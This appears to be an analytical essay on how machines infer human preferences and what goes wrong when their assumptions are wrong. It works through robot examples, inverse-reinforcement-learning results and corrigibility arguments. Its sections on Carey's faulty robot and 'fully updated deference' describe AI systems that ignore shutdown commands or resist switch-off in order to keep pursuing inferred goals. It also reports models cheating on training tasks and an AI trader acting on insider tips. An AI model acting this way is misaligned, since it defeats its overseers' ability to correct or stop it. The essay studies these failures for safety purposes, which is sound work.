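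The questions a language model chooses to ask are evidence for the pretraining view. Edelman and colleagues point out that learning what someone values requires some prior idea of what people value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. They use this to argue against treating preferences as free of theory. A model that asks about diet before recommending a restaurant has some idea of what people value, and presumably learned it from text.

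Later benchmarks make the clues harder to interpret. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), users hint at their preferences through metaphors and rhetorical questions, or develop them through experiences they mention in several conversations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses a language model to turn a written list of preferences into a dialogue that conveys them without stating them. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests whether models ignore a preference when it is irrelevant or would conflict with "the user's actual intent".

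These tests measure an important skill, but a hidden preference is easier to find when it already exists. The users in Tsaknakis and colleagues' study have fixed preferences and answer truthfully, so none of them is like Alice, whose choice at the doughnut shop door conflicts with her earlier plan. The suppression test comes closer to her situation, but its rule still requires someone to decide what the user actually intends.

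### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Amodei's full sentence about pretraining, as Lockwood quotes it, is less reassuring because it describes models as inheriting a range of humanlike motivations "or 'personas'". The writing that models learn from includes fraudsters' emails as well as advice columns, so a model can learn to imitate many kinds of people. Something other than that writing has to determine which kind it imitates when it talks to users.

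Garriga-Alonso thinks later training does this. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. He discusses an experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader, under pressure to make money, gets an inside tip and illegally trades on it. He takes this as obedience to what its managers seemed to want. He quotes a finding that instructions which strongly discourage or encourage such behaviour move its rate to nearly 0 or nearly 100 percent.

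That supports his claim that models try to follow instructions. But the model presumably had the same information about insider trading in each case, so whether it broke the law depended on what it was told to do. He also reports that models sometimes cheat on their training tasks and, when asked, admit that they cheated and call it bad. He finds this encouraging because models cheat less than he expected and developers can use models to detect the cheating. These cases also show that a model can identify an act as wrong and still commit it.

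Transformer also quotes people who are more cautious. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet much more capable than people. Human writing may also be a poorer guide to decisions no human has faced.

### Written constitutions

Designers can also write down the values they want a model to follow. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as part of a plan to train models on a "central document of values". Transformer explains that such a document depends on pretraining, because written principles can't guide a model that hasn't learned what words like "helpful" or "harmless" mean.

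A constitution can state a normative assumption directly. For example, it could tell an assistant to prioritise what users would endorse on reflection over their passing impulses. This rule would settle Alice's case in favour of the café, which no amount of observing her could do. Users could also read the rule and object to it, which is harder when an assumption is implicit in a reward model.

But suppose a user who has been dieting for months asks for the nearest doughnut shop on her birthday. She may be giving in to an impulse, or she may have looked forward to this exception for weeks. The rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the assistant will rely on whatever it has learned elsewhere about diets and birthdays. If the constitution also includes a rule about respecting people's choices, the assistant has to weigh the two rules, much as the liver allocation system had to weigh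 urgency against distance.

Edelman and colleagues warn that rules in plain text can fail badly in contexts their writers didn't foresee. A moderation system with a rule against slurs, for example, may ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Designers then have to patch the rule each time it fails. One could measure how much a constitution leaves open by giving the same document to models with different training and counting the cases where they disagree about what it requires.

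### Authors and annotators in place of engineers

In the older methods, engineers wrote their assumptions into the program. Shah and colleagues, for instance, stated their assumption that the simulated walkers planned close to optimally, so anyone could dispute it. A language model's assumptions come from text written by millions of people and then from the annotators who judge its answers. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose to make GPT-4o predict that people will maximise expected value.

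These assumptions still come from outside the person whose preferences the model is inferring, and some authors count for more than others. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and one of them writes 90 percent of the text. In that group, 80 percent think an adult who moves back in with their parents is making a mistake, compared with 20 percent in the other group. In the population as a whole, opinion is evenly split. In the text, the share who call it a mistake is

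$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

A model that learned this perfectly would treat the act as a probable error, even for someone from the group that mostly approves of it.

Information about the individual can reduce such distortions. In Park and colleagues' study, a model given only demographic facts was 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the education group it predicted best than for the one it predicted worst. Interviews and surveys cut this gap to 2.7 points. But all the participants were American adults who spoke English, so it isn't clear how well this works elsewhere.

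Engineers also still shape the process by selecting the text, hiring the annotators, writing the constitution and deciding when the model should act on its own inference about what a user wants. Their influence is now harder to trace than when they set a rationality parameter in a formula.

### An experiment to separate the views

Researchers could test whether models have learned to tell people's aims from their errors by interviewing a thousand people, as Park and colleagues did, and then recording their everyday decisions about money, food and time for several months. For each decision, a model would predict what the person will choose and whether they will later call the choice a mistake. Participants would judge their decisions once they knew the outcomes, and again two weeks later to show how stable their judgements are. Using these judgements as the standard is itself a normative assumption,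 but people who disagree about pretraining could probably accept it.

The most informative cases would be pairs of people who behave alike but judge themselves differently, such as two daily smokers, only one of whom wants to quit. If the pretraining view is right, the model should be able to use their interviews to tell them apart, even with any direct statement about smoking removed, and do nearly as well as the participants' own second judgements. If it predicts choices accurately but predicts which ones people consider mistakes no better than a rule that gives everyone the most common verdict, it has learned what most people consider a mistake and little about the individual's aims.

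Researchers could then let the same model advise the participants and check whether it steers them away from decisions it predicts they will regret. They could also repeat the experiment with models pretrained on text from different countries. If those models reached different conclusions about the same person, much of what they treat as that person's preferences would be coming from the pretraining text.

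## What happens when the designers' assumptions are wrong

Any model of preferences will rest on some wrong assumptions, whether engineers wrote them or a language model learned them from text. Russell argues that a machine that is uncertain about human preferences will let people correct it. But the machine can only be uncertain among the hypotheses it has, and it calculates its uncertainty using a model of humans that may also be wrong.

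### A wet floor

Suppose Rosa walks from her bedroom to the kitchen every morning. The corridor is the short way, but a leaking pipe has made its floor wet, so she goes round through the sunny living room. Her household robot can't detect water. Its designers gave it two hypotheses, that she wants a short path and that she wants light, with a prior of 0.5 each. With the same numbers as for dishes A and B, she would take the detour with probability 0.73 if she wanted light and 0.27 if she wanted a short path. After ten detours, each $e$ times likelier under the light hypothesis, the odds that she wants light are

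$$e^{10} \approx 22{,}026 \text{ to } 1$$

The robot now considers storing furniture in the corridor, which would block it. This is slightly useful if Rosa wants light and costs her 8 if she wants a short path. The robot could ask her first. As in the off-switch game, asking is worth the expected harm that her veto would prevent:

$$8 \times \frac{1}{22{,}027} \approx 0.0004$$

If being interrupted would make Rosa even a thousandth of a unit worse off, the robot blocks the corridor without asking her. A plumber mends the pipe the next day, and Rosa, who would have gone back to the shorter route, loses the full 8 units.

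More data made the robot worse, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. The robot favored "wants light" because it fit the data less badly than "wants a short path". A complaint from Rosa may not correct this. If the robot thinks someone who wants a short path is 100 times more likely to make that complaint than someone who wants light, the odds in favor of "wants light" fall only to 220 to 1. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI systems that modify themselves. Such a system may discard concepts that seem useless for its task, such as consent or harm, and then treat people's corrections about them as noise or isolated exceptions.

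### Which errors are harmless

Rosa's robot had the wrong hypotheses. The human model can also be wrong, and some errors in it do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which. Let $g$ be the true link between a person's reward function $R^*$ and her behaviour, and let $f$ be the link the machine assumes. With unlimited data, the machine settles on a reward function $R_h$ that explains what it sees:

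$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The error is harmless if $R_h$ and $R^*$ agree closely enough about which policies are better. Skalse and Abate use two standards of agreement. The lenient one requires $R_h$ and $R^*$ to have the same best policies, and the strict one requires them to rank all policies the same way.

| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
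|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person trades reward against randomness) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone, and she takes them 50, 10 and 40 percent of the time, choosing the worst one so often out of habit. A machine that assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule will correctly identify the best route but rank the worst one second. The error does no harm while the best route is open, but if that route closes, the machine will recommend the worst one.

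The condition on the best actions can also hold when someone is careless but fail when they give in to temptation. A person can make many random mistakes and still choose the best action more often than any other. But if Alice really prefers the café and gives in at the doughnut shop most days, her most frequent action is the wrong one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking, but it changes how soon the machine stops asking. If Rosa's robot had assumed a $\beta$ of 0.1, ten detours would have brought the odds that she wanted light only to $e$, or about 2.7 to 1. Light would still have been the more likely preference, but asking would have been worth about 2.2 instead of 0.0004.

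Skalse and Abate also show that a mistake about the person's discount factor, or about the effects of her actions, removes even the lenient guarantee under all three models. They presume that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, but leave the question for later work.

### When a small error becomes a large one

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions to measure how much wrong assumptions about human behavior can distort the inferred reward. The distance is computed after removing differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and putting both functions on the same scale. It is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

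They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance they call very large.

The commuter who could walk to the office directly or via a café shows how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.5, and the machine assumes 0.51. Since potential shaping makes no difference to the behaviour the machine expects, it may settle on the rewards in the last column:

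| Step | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 2 | −508 |
| Café to office | 4 | 1,004 |
| Home to office | 3 | 3 |

With the machine's discount factor, the café route is worth $-508 + 0.51 \times 1{,}004 = 4.04$. That is more than the 3 for going straight to the office, which explains why she stops for coffee. With her own discount factor, the café route is worth $-508 + 0.5 \times 1{,}004 = -6$. If somebody later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred rewards, the machine will send her straight to the office.

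The machine makes no mistakes in this town as long as it keeps its wrong factor, so the danger is in reusing the inferred rewards elsewhere. Those rewards are also absurd, and a prior that favoured modest numbers would exclude them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions in this way might avoid some of their negative results, but the designers would then have to be sure that the restricted set still contained the true reward function.

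Another of their theorems shows that an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can leave the inferred reward function almost opposite to the true one. This holds for every human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards, as it does under the Boltzmann rule. For example, someone who slightly prefers dish A may pick it 50.5 percent of the time, and someone who slightly prefers dish B may pick A 49.5 percent of the time. If the human model is wrong by one percentage point, the inferred preference can be for the wrong dish.

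A careless chooser with a strong preference can produce the same choice frequencies as a more careful chooser with a weak one. Getting the preference wrong does little harm if it is weak, but may do more if it is strong.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they begin with a negative result. When a person has a continuous range of actions, it is always possible to construct a model of her that is very close to the assumed one and still leads to a huge error about her rewards. The constructed model changes her behaviour only at the actions the machine has recorded. In their example, she picks a number between 0 and 1. If she has certain extreme preferences, she is a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval around the recorded number than the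 Boltzmann rule predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes her behaviour overall.

Real people are unlikely to be biased towards precisely the actions that a machine happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. Then

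$$E\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds and $D$ is the error in the human model. To calculate $D$, take $\ln(p/q)$ for each action, where $p$ is the probability that the person takes it and $q$ is the probability the model gives it, and average over what she does. Halving $D$ halves the limit on the squared error, so a better human model gives a better guarantee.

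For a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one, Hong and colleagues also limit $D$ itself. But this limit is loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it comes to

$$\frac{2 \times 5 \times 0.01}{0.10 \times 0.11} \approx 9.1$$

The formula guarantees that errors shrink together, but for realistic gaps it gives little information about their size. For example, a model that gave each of the person's actual actions a probability of only 1 in 9,000 would satisfy it. The experiments are therefore better evidence.

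In one set of experiments, a simulated walker chose between a distant goal with an unknown reward and a nearer stopping point worth 1. It had to avoid lava, and at each step it had a 30 percent chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The walker was either short-sighted or overconfident about slipping. In other experiments, simulated pilots played the video game *Lunar Lander*, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. These pilots either misjudged the engine or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

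Ten people then played a simplified version of *Lunar Lander*. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and blended it with a near-optimal pilot to make a series of human models, each closer to the real players than the last. As the models got closer, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

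These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes the shaping that misled the commuter's machine. Their experiments also leave only one number unknown. If a machine is told that someone is trying to land on a pad and has to infer only the pad's location, a slightly wrong human model can't lead it to infer that she wants to crash. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared distance. If all the numbers are small, a reward function and its exact opposite are close by that measure, even though they lead to opposite actions.

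The usual model of human behavior, Boltzmann rationality, is not always accurate. *Human irrationality* compared inference that models a person's actual irrationality with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than any of the irrationalities did when the observer knew about them. For instance, a walker who sees only four steps ahead may take a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

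### Options the person never had

A machine can also be wrong about which options someone was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

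Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four 20 by 20 grid worlds with lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from her own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. The researchers ran 24 cases of each kind of mistake and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then did than a robot with the right list. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

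| Was the best route on her list? | The robot's list compared with hers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lacks some of her routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The first two figures cancel because swapping the lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one when the person would pick the same route from either list.

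In the last row, the route she demonstrated can be the worst on the robot's list. Suppose she has only two routes, both through lava, and picks the one with slightly less of it. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad route and adds several without lava, the robot will conclude that she likes lava. The worst case had a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the average depends heavily on a few such cases.

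The researchers also tested a bias that people might plausibly have, which is considering only routes that end at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered staying away from the goal, and this mismatch alone led to a regret of 0.67. Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume a long list of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But a long list doesn't help in the peanut example or in Rosa's case, where the robot assumes she turned down a short, dry corridor that was never available to her.

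### When a robot should disobey

If a machine's beliefs are wrong, its owner might still correct it by giving an order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They prove that a robot with the right prior and the right model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

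This is a good result only if the model is right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient than it should be, but still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend richer models.

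They also prove that a robot of this kind follows an order only if that order is best under at least one of its hypotheses. Suppose a heating controller has only two hypotheses, that warmer is always better and that colder is always better. If its owner asks for a medium setting, the controller will choose an extreme however often she repeats the request, because neither hypothesis makes medium the best choice.

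Even with the right hypotheses, a robot may learn too little from a correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is best for the person's real goal but also among the best for another goal. Suppose the robot gives her real goal a probability of 0.1. Her action is the only best one for that goal and one of two equally good ones for the other. If the robot treats it as ordinary behaviour, the probability rises only to

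$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.18$$

even if she never makes mistakes.

### Carey's faulty robot

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives Soares and others' definition of a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. The off-switch game seemed to show that uncertainty about preferences makes a machine corrigible.

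Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives counterexamples in which programmers make a mistake in the reward function. In one, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as Russell recommends, but it prefers the risky action either way, so nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ will change its choice.

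The fault and a $\theta$ of 1 coincide 5 percent of the time, which costs $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$ on average. The other cases can bring at most $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$, so the person would be better off without the robot. Carey then adds a shutdown command in several ways:

| Safeguard | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the command | Negative |
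| The program forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| As above, but it can avoid the place where the command works | Avoids that place | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
| A reward equal to what it expects from carrying on | Shuts down if avoiding the command costs a little, but not if it brings a small gain | Positive or negative |

The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe action first. A working robot obeys and earns 1, while a faulty one tries to take the risky action and the person shuts it down, which earns 0.

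Carey invented the numbers, so the example doesn't show how often such faults occur. But it does show that the earlier theorems depend on the robot's probabilities being correct, which the faulty robot's are not. As Carey points out, people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where the programmers have made a mistake.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more general objection. A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't may do better by learning it and then acting alone. *Updated deference* calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

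*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a powerful AI that has been making blue paperclips. When its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, the AI concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. A world full of the right product is worth 1, and a world full of the wrong one is worth 0. The AI expects that people would reach 0.8 on whichever scale is correct if it let them take over.

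| Option | Expected value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Guess, or make half of each | 0.5 |
| Let people switch it off | 0.8 |
| Resist, find out which they want, then make it | 1, minus the cost of finding out |

The AI does better by letting people switch it off than by guessing what they prefer, as Russell's argument predicts. But it does better still by resisting and finding out, unless finding out lowers the payoff by more than 0.2. If people actually want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will learn their favourite colour and keep running.

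Making the AI believe that it can't find out what people want would not prevent this. An AI that learns nothing from people's behaviour has no reason to think they would choose well after switching it off, so it would act on the average of its remaining hypotheses, as the robot in the garage did when its owner was out of reach. A sufficiently intelligent AI would also foresee that it will stop deferring, so it may resist before it has learned anything.

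Russell argued in reply to the post that a method for learning preferences is real progress even if people still have to get the method right. Somebody who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write down a procedure for finding it and prove the procedure correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences would be much simpler than a list of the preferences. But he answered that nobody has such a rule, and that if an AI has a wrong one, the fact that the rule refers to people won't be enough to make the AI let them switch it off.

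Russell also argues that the AI would eventually let people switch it off, and that seeing why requires following it as it gradually learns from a weak prior. Whether he is right depends on that prior giving some probability to what people actually want. If it does, and the human model is sound, the AI should move towards the truth. With a prior that rules out what people want, the AI will become confident of something false, as Rosa's robot did.

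Yudkowsky's argument is sound for an AI that can learn what it needs without deferring to people and can successfully resist them. Rosa's robot could do neither if she can unplug it. Yudkowsky adds that the same reasoning applies if the AI's idea of what people want is wrong by only 1 percent or 0.1 percent. His argument shows that such an AI would resist correction, but not how much harm its error would do, because that depends on what the AI has got wrong.

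### Priors that exclude nothing

The obvious remedy is a broader prior. Suppose Rosa's robot had a third hypothesis, that something is temporarily wrong with the corridor, with a thousandth of the prior probability of the light hypothesis. If the third hypothesis predicts every detour with near certainty, ten detours multiply its odds against the light hypothesis by $1/0.73^{10}$, or about 23. The odds are then about 1 to 44, which is a probability of about 0.022, so asking is worth roughly $8 \times 0.022 = 0.18$. That is nearly 500 times the earlier figure and enough to justify a brief question, even though the light hypothesis is still much more probable.

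Someone has to think of the extra hypothesis or build a system that can. A language model trained on text about leaks and wet floors might suggest it. The designers can't include every possibility because, as Carey notes, no machine could reason about all possible worlds and all possible values. The machine would need shortcuts, and the designers would have to choose them without serious mistakes.

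A prior that excludes nothing includes the explanation that Rosa hates everything she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't rule out this explanation, so its influence depends on the weight the designers give it. A broad prior is less likely to leave out the truth, but its weights still depend on normative assumptions.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot could also check whether its best hypothesis fits Rosa's behavior. If she wanted light, she would take the detour about 73 percent of the time, so the probability of her taking it ten times in a row would be $0.73^{10}$, or 4 percent. A robot that raises an alarm below 5 percent would raise it here, while one that waits for 1 percent would not. After twenty detours in a row, the probability is 0.2 percent, and both would raise the alarm. But if the robot may also adjust its estimate of how strongly she wants light,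 it can explain any number of detours perfectly and never raise the alarm.

Now suppose the pipe leaks on only seven mornings out of ten, and Rosa takes the corridor on the other three. The odds for light are then $e^{7-3}$, or about 55 to 1. Seven detours in ten is almost exactly what the light hypothesis predicts, so a robot that only counts detours will find nothing wrong. It would have to record the state of the floor to notice that the detours coincide with the leaks, but its designers didn't expect the floor to matter.

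Researchers have proposed several ways to check for wrong assumptions. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot return to a safe default behaviour when a person does something its model rules out. Milli and colleagues note that a robot acting on the single best-fitting reward function should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if its model implies disobeying, the model is probably missing something. They also propose that a robot follow orders for a fixed number of steps while it tests whether it can predict them, and keep obeying if it can't.

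Carey shows how this last test can fail. Suppose a person always orders the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot record both as the same action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test and from then on always carries out the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later command to shut down. The test relies on the robot's categories being right, and the robot can't check them with data it has already sorted into those categories.

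### Lowering confidence

A machine that suspects its model is wrong could give each observation less weight. If Rosa's robot counted each detour as a tenth of one, it would draw the same conclusions as the robot with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and would ask. But it would learn slowly from everybody. Someone who really loved the light would have to take the detour a hundred times before the robot was as sure as it would otherwise be after ten.

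The robot could reduce the weight only when its hypotheses fit badly, which would leave people whose behavior they fit well unaffected. But the robot would have to detect the bad fit, and it fails to do so on mornings when the pipe leaks on and off. In either version, the designers have to decide how much to trust the model, and they can't rely on the robot's own probabilities for this because those come from the same model.

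Experience with other robots could reveal how often a robot's confident conclusions are wrong. Suppose a company finds that one in fifty of its robots' near-certain conclusions about their owners is wrong. Asking Rosa is then worth about $8/50 = 0.16$, whatever her own robot has calculated. The error rate is empirical, so the company can revise it as complaints come in, but measuring it still requires a normative assumption about who decides whether a conclusion was wrong.

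### Limits from outside the model

The remaining option is to restrict what the machine may do, whatever it believes. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would override the rest of the system, even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and preferably a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible, although the table of safeguards shows how easily that incentive can go wrong. Benavoli and colleagues try to get the incentive right by giving shutdown absolute priority.

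A limit can also cover particular actions. If the designers had required Rosa's robot to ask before blocking any route through the house, she would have told it about the pipe. Rosa would have had to answer a few unnecessary questions, but the rule would have worked even though neither the designers nor the robot knew why she took the detour.

Such rules also contain assumptions about who may give the command, what counts as blocking a route and which actions are dangerous enough to need permission. These assumptions are easier to inspect than a prior over everything Rosa might want, and engineers can test them before the robot enters her home. But the rules protect her only from dangers that somebody foresaw. A rule about blocked routes wouldn't stop the robot from taking down her living-room curtains to let in more light.
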